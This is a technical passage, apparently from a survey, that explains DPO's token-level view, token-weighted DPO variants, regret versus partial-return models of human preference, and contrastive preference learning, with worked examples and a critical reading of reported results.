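They also tested a prediction of the theory. Suppose a search looks for the partial answer that maximizes the reward so far plus the value of the state reached, with α log π_ref added to each token's reward. By the identity, this sum equals V*(s₀) plus α log π* of the partial answer. Searching for probable text under a DPO policy should therefore work like a search guided by a reward model and a value function, without needing either. Beam search is a simple way to do this. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial answers, extends each by a token, and again keeps the most probable.

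GPT-4 compared the model's summaries for 256 held-out Reddit prompts with the summaries people had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer summaries. Rafailov and colleagues interpret this as over-optimisation, in which a strong search finds text that scores well under an imperfect learned reward.

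The improvement is probably not due to chance, since the standard error of a win rate on 256 prompts is about three percentage points. But the comparison covers only DPO models, at three temperatures, so it can't show how much beam search would have helped a model without preference training. The result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it. The paper also uses the token-level view to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers, which a later section discusses.

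### Giving tokens different weights

Plain DPO adds up the log-ratios of all tokens with equal weight. Many researchers have since tried to make the loss reflect which tokens matter, and their methods differ mainly in where that information comes from. *TGDPO* (2025) makes the temperature depend on a separate token-level reward. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) has a language model judge the two answers and weights each token by how much attention the judge gave it. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calculates a risk score for each token from DPO's own log-ratios.

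By the identity, each log-ratio contains V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ). These differences cancel along the sequence only if they all have the same weight. With unequal weights, the values of intermediate states remain in the loss. They don't cancel between the two answers either, because the answers pass through different states once their first tokens differ.

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces DPO's assumption about preferences with a stronger one, that the Bradley–Terry model holds at every position. Given the two texts so far, the next token of the preferred answer beats the next token of the rejected one with a probability that depends on their scores. A token's score is its Q-value or advantage under the reference policy, so it measures how well the reference policy, rather than the best policy, would carry on from there. Because the two tokens follow different texts, the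 comparison violates the same-start condition at nearly every step. The method corrects for the difference between the two states by multiplying in a factor, estimated with a small additional network or from the divergence between the policy and the reference policy.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds and the network is flexible enough, minimising the loss yields the optimal policy for their token-level objective. The assumption is hard to believe literally. For example, the twentieth token of one answer may be "the" while the twentieth of the other is the middle of a number, and nobody has a preference between those. They describe the method as a surrogate and say that improving local decisions isn't always enough.

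The method did well in the paper's tests. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. TDPO is an earlier method that adds a penalty for each token.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TokenRatio, better variant | 60.95 | 70.50 |

One of the largest gains over DPO was on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where Mistral scored 39.34, up from 34.87 with DPO. These benchmarks measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the method rewards the right tokens or helps for some other reason.

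The same question applies to *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which weights tokens to limit the effect of mistaken labels. In one of its examples, the wrong answer to a question about Australia's capital is "The capital of Australia is Sydney, as it is the largest city." Most of those words are harmless, but a loss that weights all tokens equally will penalize them as much as "Sydney". PORT ranks the probabilities of all the tokens in a training batch. When the rejected answer's token ranks far above the preferred answer's token at the same position, PORT treats this as a sign of a mistaken label and reduces the weight.

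Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the labels in a collection of comparisons about harmless answers and measured the share of the trained model's answers that were safe. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, PORT reached 0.56 and DPO 0.45. With 40 per cent flipped, PORT reached 0.53, the best competing method 0.48 and DPO 0.38. PORT therefore made training more robust to flipped labels. Their direct evidence about tokens is a correlation of 0.45, across 8,752 tokens, between the gap in ranks and an estimate of how strongly a mislabelled token would disturb training. Another experiment found that PORT learns faster from reliable pairs than from ambiguous ones, but it compared whole pairs rather than the tokens within them.

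The size of the weights is another reason for caution. Zhu and colleagues' settings keep every weight between 1.1 and 2.0, so each token counts for more than it does in plain DPO. This has much the same effect as raising α by half, which could account for some of the improvement.

*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) instead takes the weights from DPO's log-ratios during training. In ordinary DPO, Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest log-ratios early in training overlapped by only 56 per cent with those that had the largest late in training. They conclude that early log-ratios are noisy and later ones more trustworthy. The ranking of tokens does become more similar to the final ranking as training goes on, but that would happen whatever the final ranking was, so it doesn't by itself show that the final ranking is right.

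Their better evidence comes from comparing two ways of using the signal. With Llama-3-8B and one of two sources of preference labels, plain DPO won 40.8 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions. Weights fixed early in training raised this only to 41.2 per cent, while weights that kept changing raised it to 50.6. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, the changing weights scored 6.9, below plain DPO's 8.2. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this conflict. They also acknowledge that their loss is an approximation, because the state-dependent terms no longer cancel.

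Mixed results like these make wide testing important. *GAW-PO* (2026) observes that most earlier token-level methods were tested either in a single domain or on dialogue, safety and summarisation, with language models as judges.

### Does the credit land on the right tokens?

A more direct test uses the log-ratios of a DPO-trained model as token rewards for another purpose. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*. In one worked solution, DPO gave high rewards to line breaks but not to the amounts of money on which the answer depended. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair in which DPO's rewards are nearly uniform. They identify several wrong tokens but miss subtler differences. Each of these is a single example that could have been hand-picked, as could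 the edited Reddit summaries.

Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with rewards from different 70-billion-parameter models. One reward model scored only the complete solution. DPO's log-ratios and Q-RM each gave a reward for every token. Q-RM, which Chen and colleagues propose, trains a separate network to score tokens instead of deriving the scores from a model that also has to generate text. All three learned from the same comparisons. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on two mathematics benchmarks, after training with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm.

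| Source of reward | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the complete solution | 46.74 | 48.58 |
| DPO's log-ratios | 48.03 | 47.55 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 |

Compared with a single score at the end, DPO's credit for individual steps helped slightly with one algorithm and hurt slightly with the other. Accurate credit should have beaten the single score, because the learner could use it to identify which steps to change. Q-RM's results suggest that the comparisons contained more usable information about individual tokens than DPO extracted.

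*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to a mismatch between training and use. Training constrains only the sum of the log-ratios over a complete answer, and many ways of dividing that sum among the tokens fit the data equally well. The value later read off for a single step is therefore one that training never constrained. The paper instead trains the average of the same log-ratios, taken up to each point in a solution, to predict whether the solution will turn out to be correct. This needs only the final verdict, not labels for individual steps.

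They tested both on ProcessBench, which asks a model to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution, if there is one. The F1 score here balances finding mistakes against accepting correct solutions. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B, DPO's log-ratios scored 27.8 out of 100, and the retrained ones scored 39.1. Both used the same form, α log(π/π_ref), so DPO's lower score comes from judging only whole answers. A larger model does better even with plain DPO. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) lists an average of 43.2 for one based on Llama-3.1-8B, though that model's scores on the four sets of problems range from 26.7 to 72.1.

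*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) gives the most favourable account, reporting that log-ratios trained only on outcomes beat other ways of scoring solutions on the MATH benchmark, and that adding training on step labels brought no improvement. Gao and colleagues don't dispute that such scores can rank complete solutions of a familiar kind. Training does constrain the sum of the log-ratios, which is all that ranking needs, but locating a mistake depends on how that sum is divided among the steps.

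## Do people compare sequences by their rewards or by the quality of the decisions?

The start value, the end value and luck are obstacles for DPO only because the Bradley–Terry model scored each sequence by its rewards, which assumes that people do the same. If people instead judge a sequence by the quality of its decisions, its score is a sum of optimal advantages, which doesn't contain those three terms.

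### Partial return and regret

The *partial return model* puts the sums of rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( Σ₁ r(sₜ,aₜ) − Σ₂ r(sₜ,aₜ) ).

Σ₁ and Σ₂ run over the steps of segments 1 and 2. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed the *regret model*, which puts the optimal advantage in place of the reward:

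P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( Σ₁ A*(sₜ,aₜ) − Σ₂ A*(sₜ,aₜ) ) = σ( regret(2) − regret(1) ).

The regret of a segment is −Σ A*(sₜ,aₜ). It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. (V*, Q* and A* are the ordinary ones here, without an entropy bonus or a penalty.) When each action has only one possible result, regret simplifies to

regret = V*(s₀) − ( Σ r(sₜ,aₜ) + V*(s_T) ).

A segment's regret is the reward an optimal policy could have earned from the segment's start, minus the sum of the reward the segment earned and the reward an optimal policy could still earn from its end.

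Suppose reaching a goal gives a reward of 10, each step gives a reward of -1, and the start is 5 steps from the goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it.

| | Two steps towards | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the start | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the final state | 7 | 3 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial return model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, while the regret model predicts that they choose the one heading for the goal with probability σ(4) = 0.98.

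Partial return can also favour the wrong clip. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, but the crash lies outside the first clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return.

The two models also treat luck differently. In the earlier delivery robot example, route A always earns 1, while route B averages 2 but usually earns nothing. Under the regret model, every run along B has a regret of 0 and every run along A has a regret of 1. People would then choose the B run 73 per cent of the time, whatever it earned. The best policy also takes B 73 per cent of the time when α is 1.

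Both models make the same predictions under the three conditions that let DPO carry over to sequences. Ordinary comparisons of two chatbot answers to the same prompt meet those conditions, so they can't show which model describes people better.

### What people chose in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested this with a game in which a van drives around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and either one ends the drive. Any other move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A roadblock costs 1 more, and a coin gives 1 back. They designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares. The game is therefore a fairly demanding test of the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

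Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, learned the rules, practised on several maps and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step drives. They could choose either drive, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. Of 143 participants, Knox and colleagues dropped 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 comparisons. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well.

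Knox and colleagues then gave each model the true rewards and checked how well it predicted the choices. The table gives the average loss, calculated the same way as for a reward model, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Rewards, start value and end value with fitted weights | 0.55 |

In the last row, where the weight on the rewards is set to 1, the value of the final state has a weight of 0.94 and the value of the starting state has a weight of −0.53. The partial return model sets both of these weights to 0, and the regret model sets them to 1 and −1. People took the future into account almost as much as the regret model assumes, but adjusted only about half as much as it assumes for a good or bad starting position. All the losses are fairly close to the loss from guessing by coin toss, so these models all leave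 much about individual choices unexplained.

In the next test, Knox and colleagues hid the rewards, learned a reward function from the comparisons under each model, and computed the best policy for each learned function. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, and counted scores above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

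They found a similar pattern in simulations on 100 random grids, where each model learned from choices it had generated. After 30 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 grids and the partial return model did so on 73. After 3,000 comparisons, the numbers were 96 and 91.

The human data include a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues collected only to help the partial return model. On the first batch of 1,437 comparisons, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7, which is far worse than random driving.

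### Why partial return can fail with unlimited data

The collapse to −12.7 comes from a lack of *identifiability*. A preference model is identifiable if, with unlimited choices generated by the model, it is always possible to recover a reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model can fail to be in three situations.

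One problem arises when a task can last for different lengths of time. If we add 2 to every reward in the example with the goal, each step gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. The partial return of every two-step clip rises by 4, so the differences between clips and the predicted choices stay the same. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore can't distinguish the two reward functions, even though the best policy under the new one is to wander forever and never reach the goal.

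In the first batch of data from the delivery game, both drives in a pair always had the same number of ordinary moves, so the choices couldn't be used to tell whether a move cost or earned money. The second batch included drives that ended before the third step, with zero reward for the remaining time. When Knox and colleagues removed only those drives from the full data, partial return again scored −12.7.

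Preferences based on partial return can also fail to show which action is better when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble either wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better choice, but if the prize were 9, the safe action would be better. Someone who always picks the higher partial return gives the same answers in both cases, because winning beats playing safe and playing safe beats losing. If people sometimes err, how often they err can reveal something about the size of the prize, but learning from this depends on their errors following the assumed formula.

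Knox and colleagues simulated ten grids with risky squares that gave a reward of either 1,000 or −50 with equal probability. Regret led to near-optimal policies on all ten grids, while partial return led to them on none, whether or not the simulated choices contained errors.

If segments are only one step long, the discount factor doesn't affect their partial returns, so we can't infer from people's choices how much they care about later rewards. This is true of RLHF for language models when it treats a whole reply as a single action.

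The proof for the regret model starts from the fact that a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. With unlimited data, the segments that no other segment beats are therefore the optimal ones, and together they show which actions are optimal in each state. The proof holds even if people never err, but it assumes that they choose by regret, which the delivery data only partly support.

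Regret is harder to use than partial return for learning a reward function, because V* and Q* change each time training changes the reward function, and recomputing them means solving the whole task again. Knox and colleagues approximated them from a set of policies prepared in advance, which was slower than learning with partial return. CPL avoids the problem by fitting the policy directly, without computing V* or Q*.

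### Getting people to follow the model

Researchers can also try to change how people answer, rather than changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this, mostly in the delivery game. They taught everyone the rewards and wanted to influence only how people turned them into choices.

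- **Extra information.** The screen showed each drive's partial return or its regret. Nobody told participants to use the number. The two groups had 39 and 43 people, and a control group of 42 saw no numbers.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on 18 pairs, mostly with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs. The question also changed, for instance to "which path has the highest score so far?", so the effect combines training with new wording. Each group had 10 people. A follow-up trained people in the delivery game and tested them in a space game with different rewards.
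- **A reworded question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had 9 people.

Another follow-up, with 10 people per group, added tunnels that moved the van to a random place. With chance involved, people can look ahead and still give credit for good luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this the *change-in-expected-return model*. It uses the simplified regret formula with the state the van actually reached, so a lucky exit from a tunnel counts in the drive's favour. To encourage people to judge drives this way, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

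The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the target model, if that model always picks the better segment.

| Intervention | Target model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
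| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the four experiments without tunnels, the control groups' preferences matched the regret model more often than the partial return model, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Regret had the advantage even in the training and wording experiments, which used drives with random actions. This answers a possible objection to the 2022 study, that regret did better there because Knox and colleagues had deliberately chosen many pairs on which the two models make opposite predictions.

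Moving people towards partial return was easier, partly because they started further from it. In the new game, those trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. Yet they agreed more with the rule they had learned. In the original game, average agreement was 6.3 out of 7 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

The groups were small, so these results call for caution. In the training and wording experiments, only nine or ten people produced each set of comparisons, but the significance tests treat every comparison as a separate observation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also excluded many participants for poor understanding or inattention, including 33 of 60 in the experiment with reworded questions. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that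 learned about regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

The interventions usually led to better learned rewards as well. One exception was the group trained on partial return in the original game, whose choices followed the model closely but often led to poor policies. This is probably again because comparing partial returns doesn't reveal a constant added to every reward. The results improved when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one drive reached the destination early. Getting people to follow a preference model therefore doesn't help much if the model can't identify the right policy.

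### What a reward model learns from regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why reward-model RLHF has worked well even if people choose by regret, which would mean it has used the wrong formula for years.

Training a reward model on clips means finding a function g(s,a) whose sums over the clips predict people's choices. This function approximates the reward if people choose by partial return, but if they choose by regret, it approximates A*, which developers then treat as a reward.

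With an exact A*, this mistake does no harm, because the optimal policies are the same as under the true reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and no action has more, so a policy's total can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if the policy chooses an optimal action every time. In the goal example, a step towards the goal now earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so each wrong step is penalised immediately. Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster from A* than from the true reward, even when A* was estimated from simulated comparisons.

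The discount factor also stops mattering, which suggests another way to interpret RLHF for chatbots. Developers train on single replies as if nothing followed them, although conversations continue. If raters judge replies by regret, the "reward model" estimates A*, and choosing the reply with the highest score is right even in a long conversation. In the earlier example of the wine-stained jacket, a rater who judged by regret would have preferred the clarifying question to the immediate answer. If raters instead prefer the reply that looks more complete, the reward model doesn't estimate A*.

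Approximation error can break the equivalence. Comparisons of equal-length clips determine g only up to an added constant, as they do a reward. Suppose that, in the goal example, training gets every difference in g right but makes every value 1.5 too high. A step towards the goal then earns 1.5 and a step away earns -0.5. A policy can earn 1 by stepping forward and back, and can repeat this forever, so reinforcement learning without discounting produces a policy that never reaches the goal. A policy that takes the action with the highest g in each state still goes straight to the goal.

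Conversely, if every loop has a negative total, the policy tries to end the task even when continuing would be better. Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of g in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which use would do better. The mistake was therefore usually harmless in these small tasks, but when it mattered, it affected whether the policy would finish the task.

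Adding clips that continue past the end of a task, where nothing more happens, moved the highest g in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. Developers could also subtract the highest g in each state from every g in that state. This makes the two uses equivalent, but is safe only if people choose by regret. Developers who are willing to assume that can skip reinforcement learning and pick the action with the highest g.

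Partial return may also be the safer assumption in practice when nobody knows how raters choose. In the 2022 simulations, assuming partial return when choices were based on regret worked better than assuming regret when choices were based on partial return. Regret did best when its assumption was true, but its performance seemed to suffer more when the assumption was false.

### What the rater has to know

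In both human studies, people judged short drives on small grids after learning the exact rewards. Raters in real applications aren't told the rewards, and the best way to fold a shirt or lead a long conversation is much harder to see than the best route to a red marker. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues name robotics as a next step and note that training on comparisons of multi-turn conversations is not yet widespread.

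Some indirect evidence comes from outside these grids. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that when Christiano and colleagues fitted rewards to people's comparisons using partial return, the learned rewards partly reflected what was about to happen. We would expect this if the raters were looking ahead, but it doesn't show that they were comparing the clips with optimal behaviour.

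Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, doubt that raters can judge regret against the optimal policy, since they may not know what that policy is. Their model scores a clip by its rewards plus a rough estimate of how well the policy shown would do from the final step onwards, so a rater only has to extrapolate from the clip. Robot experiments covered later raise the related possibility of measuring regret against the behaviour policy instead.

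Raters can also be wrong about how the world works. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it stepping left to the edge, and the other shows it taking two steps towards the treasure. Someone who believes that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back in on the right, prefers the step to the left. If the grid doesn't wrap around, a learner that models the grid correctly and assumes people compare clips by regret will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

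Marklund and Van Roy propose the *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value the person believes the final state has. Fitting the rewards and the believed values as separate functions lets the learner attribute the preference for the left edge to a mistaken belief. They prove that the rewards learned this way rank complete futures as the person would, if the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue. Knox and colleagues had tested a similar score on the delivery data, using the true optimal values instead of people's beliefs. It led to near-optimal policies no more often than regret did.

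Separating goals from beliefs requires a learned reward function, and direct preference methods don't learn one. A policy that learned directly from this person's choices would also go left, and no one could tell from the policy whether the person wanted the robot at the edge or was wrong about the grid.

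## How does contrastive preference learning turn comparisons of sequences into a policy?

CPL uses the regret model without computing regret. When the objective includes an entropy bonus, an action's optimal advantage and its probability under the optimal policy determine each other. The preference model can therefore use a policy network's action probabilities in place of advantages, and fitting the model to people's choices trains the policy.

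### From advantages to a loss

With discounting, the regret model gives the probability that a person prefers one segment (+) to another (−) as

P(+ ≻ −) = σ( Σ₊ γᵗ A*(sₜ,aₜ) − Σ₋ γᵗ A*(sₜ,aₜ) ).

Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the steps of the two segments, and t counts from the start of each. A* is the version with an entropy bonus, for which π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/α). Taking logarithms gives

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

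Substituting this into the preference model leaves π* as the only unknown:

P(+ ≻ −) = σ( Σ₊ γᵗ α log π*(aₜ|sₜ) − Σ₋ γᵗ α log π*(aₜ|sₜ) ).

As in DPO, a trainable network π_θ then replaces the unknown π*. The CPL loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( Σ₊ γᵗ α log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − Σ₋ γᵗ α log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ) ].

Computing the loss in contrastive preference learning (CPL) takes only the probabilities that the policy assigns to recorded actions in recorded states. Training needs no simulator or model of the transitions, and the segments can come from any policy, good or bad. It also needs no estimate of the value of later states, because CPL relies on the rater to have already recognized that, for example, aligning a robot's gripper helps later. A reinforcement learning algorithm would have to learn this.

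This loss doesn't contain the start value, end value and luck terms that caused problems for DPO, because the regret model assumes that raters give no credit for a good starting position or a lucky break, and full credit for the prospects at the end of the clip. That assumption keeps the terms out of the formula from the start, so no algebra is needed to remove them.

The entropy bonus also slightly changes the assumption about how people judge clips. Knox and colleagues tested ordinary advantages, which are zero for every optimal action. With the bonus, an action's advantage also depends on how many good alternatives there were. Suppose one state has a single sensible action and another has ten equally sensible ones. The best policy takes the single action almost always and each of the ten about a tenth of the time, so the advantages are about 0 and α log 0.1 = −2.3α. At α = 1, the model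 predicts that people prefer a clip of the single action to a clip of one of the ten 91 per cent of the time, although neither clip contains a mistake. At α = 0.1 the figure is 56 per cent, so the two versions of regret differ little when the temperature is low.

### Why not learn the advantages themselves?

In every state, an optimal advantage function A(s,a) must make exp(A(s,a)/α) sum to 1 over the actions. Most functions don't meet this condition, and the comparisons don't enforce it. One could still train a network with unrestricted outputs A_θ(s,a) on the comparisons, as in reward modelling, and then derive a policy from it, but the network might not learn an optimal advantage.

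At α = 5, the gripper's advantages were −1.57 for aligning and −6.57 for grabbing. Dividing them by α and taking exponentials gives 0.73 and 0.27, which sum to 1. Adding 1 to every advantage in every state leaves all comparisons between segments of equal length unchanged, but the exponentials then sum to 1.22, and no reward function has the shifted values as its optimal advantages. With two actions, a programmer could check the sum. If an action is a set of forces on the joints of an arm, the sum becomes an integral over all possible forces. Training would have to keep this integral equal to 1 in every state, but the integral has no formula for a general neural network.

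A policy network meets the condition automatically. For discrete actions, its last layer exponentiates the raw scores and divides the results by their total. For continuous actions, the network typically outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, whose integral is known. Either way, α log π_θ is correctly normalised throughout training. In a learned reward, an unknown constant could determine whether a policy ever finished its task. CPL has no such constant, because adding one to all the log-probabilities would mean the probabilities no longer totalled one.

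Knox and colleagues avoided the normalising constant by taking the action with the highest learned score in each state. This requires searching all the actions at every step, which they note can itself be hard when there are many. A policy network can sample an action without this search.

### One comparison and one gradient step

In an example with two segments of two steps each, α = 1 and no discounting, the current policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in the other segment 0.3 and 0.4. The sums of the log-probabilities are −1.20 and −2.12. They differ by 0.92, so the modelled probability of the preference is σ(0.92) = 0.714 and the loss is −log 0.714 = 0.336. With these settings, the same probability can be calculated from the products of the action probabilities, as 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12) = 0.714.

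For the same policy, lowering α to 0.1 shrinks the difference to 0.092 and the modelled preference to 0.523, and raises the loss to 0.648, close to the 0.693 that a 50 per cent prediction would give. Training then has to push the probabilities further apart to fit the choice, so a low α turns mild preferences into nearly deterministic behaviour. If raters prefer one action to another in the same state 73 per cent of the time, the policy has to make the preferred action 2.7 times as probable as the other at α = 1, but about 22,000 times as probable at α = 0.1.

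A gradient step changes the parameters in the direction

α (1 − P) [ Σ₊ γᵗ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) − Σ₋ γᵗ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ],

where P is the modelled probability of the choice that the rater made. The bracket raises the probabilities of the preferred segment's actions and lowers those of the other segment's. As in DPO, the factor 1 − P keeps the step small when the policy was already confident of the right choice.

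Suppose the four steps all happen in different states, each state offers two actions, and the policy stores a separate raw score for each action. With α = 1, one update with step size 1 then has the following effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred segment, first action | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Preferred segment, second action | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Other segment, first action | 0.30 | 0.22 |
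| Other segment, second action | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Modelled preference | 0.714 | 0.839 |
| Loss | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With α = 0.1, the initial changes to the raw scores would be about a sixth as large. In a real network, states share parameters, so a step also changes the probabilities in states that neither segment visited.

Both actions in the preferred segment became more probable. If the second was a mistake that the first made up for, this step reinforced the mistake, and only other comparisons can correct it. CPL therefore relies on varied comparisons to assign credit to individual actions. Training pushes an action's probability both up and down if the action appears about equally often in preferred and rejected segments, and mostly up if the action is good. Discounting adds a smaller distortion if the rater doesn't discount in the same way. At γ = 0.99, the last action in a segment of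 64 steps has 53 per cent of the weight of the first.

### Every learned policy is optimal for some reward

Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function *consistent* if it is the optimal advantage function for some reward function. They prove that CPL always learns a consistent advantage function, however few comparisons it is trained on.

The proof constructs the reward. Take the learned policy π and let each action earn r(s,a) = α log π(a|s). Any policy π′ then receives, on average in each state, this reward plus its entropy bonus:

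E[ α log π(a|s) − α log π′(a|s) ] = −α KL(π′ ‖ π).

The average is over the actions that π′ takes. The result is never positive, and it is zero only if π′ equals π, so π is the best policy for this reward. Under π, the rewards and the entropy bonus cancel, so every state has a value of zero and the optimal advantage is the reward itself, α log π. In the gripper example, the average reward would be −2.91 and the entropy bonus 2.91.

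This proof doesn't use the comparisons, so it applies equally to an untrained network and to one trained on random labels, much as any language model is optimal for some reward on its tokens. Consistency rules out advantages that contradict one another, which a network with unrestricted outputs could produce, but it doesn't bring the implied reward closer to the rater's. The proof also doesn't support Hejna and colleagues' claim that more preference data can only improve the implied reward, since the added labels could be careless or biased.

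The same calculation shows that if a reward model learned A* perfectly, reinforcement learning on it would produce the same policy as on the true reward. This extends Knox and colleagues' result to objectives with an entropy bonus. So if raters judge by regret, CPL and reward-model RLHF have the same target, but CPL reaches it more simply. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses CPL because it needs only supervised learning, though learning a reward would in principle lead to an equivalent policy.

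### What unlimited comparisons would teach

The stronger theorem is that CPL recovers the best policy for the raters' own reward, given unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model.

With unlimited data, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability of each choice equals its actual frequency. If people choose one segment in a pair 71.4 per cent of the time, for example, the lowest possible average loss for that pair is 0.598, not zero. This leaves open whether a different policy could make the same predictions.

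Let D(s,a) be the learned advantage minus the true one. If all the predictions are right, the discounted sum of D must be the same for every segment, because only a shared error cancels in every comparison. Two segments that differ only in their last action therefore have equal sums of D, so D is the same for both last actions. This means the learned advantages in that state are all wrong by the same amount. That amount must be zero, because the exponentials of the learned advantages sum to 1, and so do those of the true ones. The same argument then applies to the second-to-last action, and so on back to the first.

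Hejna and colleagues' own proof removes the last step by summing over all possible last actions. As written, that works only without discounting, because the exponentials no longer sum to 1 once a discount multiplies the advantages. Comparing segments that differ in one action avoids the difficulty, so the theorem survives for any positive discount factor. It rests on four assumptions:

- Raters choose by the discounted sum of optimal advantages, with errors that follow the logistic formula. The errors are necessary. If raters never erred when comparing two actions in the same state, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the log-probabilities grew, and training would never settle on π*.
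- The comparisons cover every possible segment, and every state is reachable. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of them, which is the subject of the next section.
- The developers know the raters' discount factor. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a discount factor is hard to communicate to a person, and suggest learning it along with the policy. For segments of one step it isn't needed, since γ⁰ = 1 and the rater's view of the future is already inside A*.
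- The network can represent π*. A policy that outputs a single bell curve can't, for example, represent going around an obstacle on either side but never straight ahead.

### DPO as the one-step case

In general, the optimal advantage is

A*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)] − V*(s).

If the problem ends after one action, there is no next state, and this becomes r(s,a) − V*(s). If both segments also start in the same state, V*(s) cancels and the regret model turns into the familiar model for rewards:

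P(+ ≻ −) = σ( r(s,a⁺) − r(s,a⁻) ).

This is the preference model that Rafailov and colleagues assumed for DPO. To arrive at DPO's loss, it remains only to replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for leaving a reference policy. The best policy is then π_ref(a|s) exp(A*(s,a)/α), so

A*(s,a) = α log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

When each sequence is a single action, CPL with a reference policy has exactly the same loss as DPO. Without a reference policy, it is equivalent to DPO with a reference policy that gives every action the same probability.

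Nothing in the substitution depends on having one step, so it also works for longer segments:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( Σ₊ γᵗ α log( π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) − Σ₋ γᵗ α log( π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) ) ].

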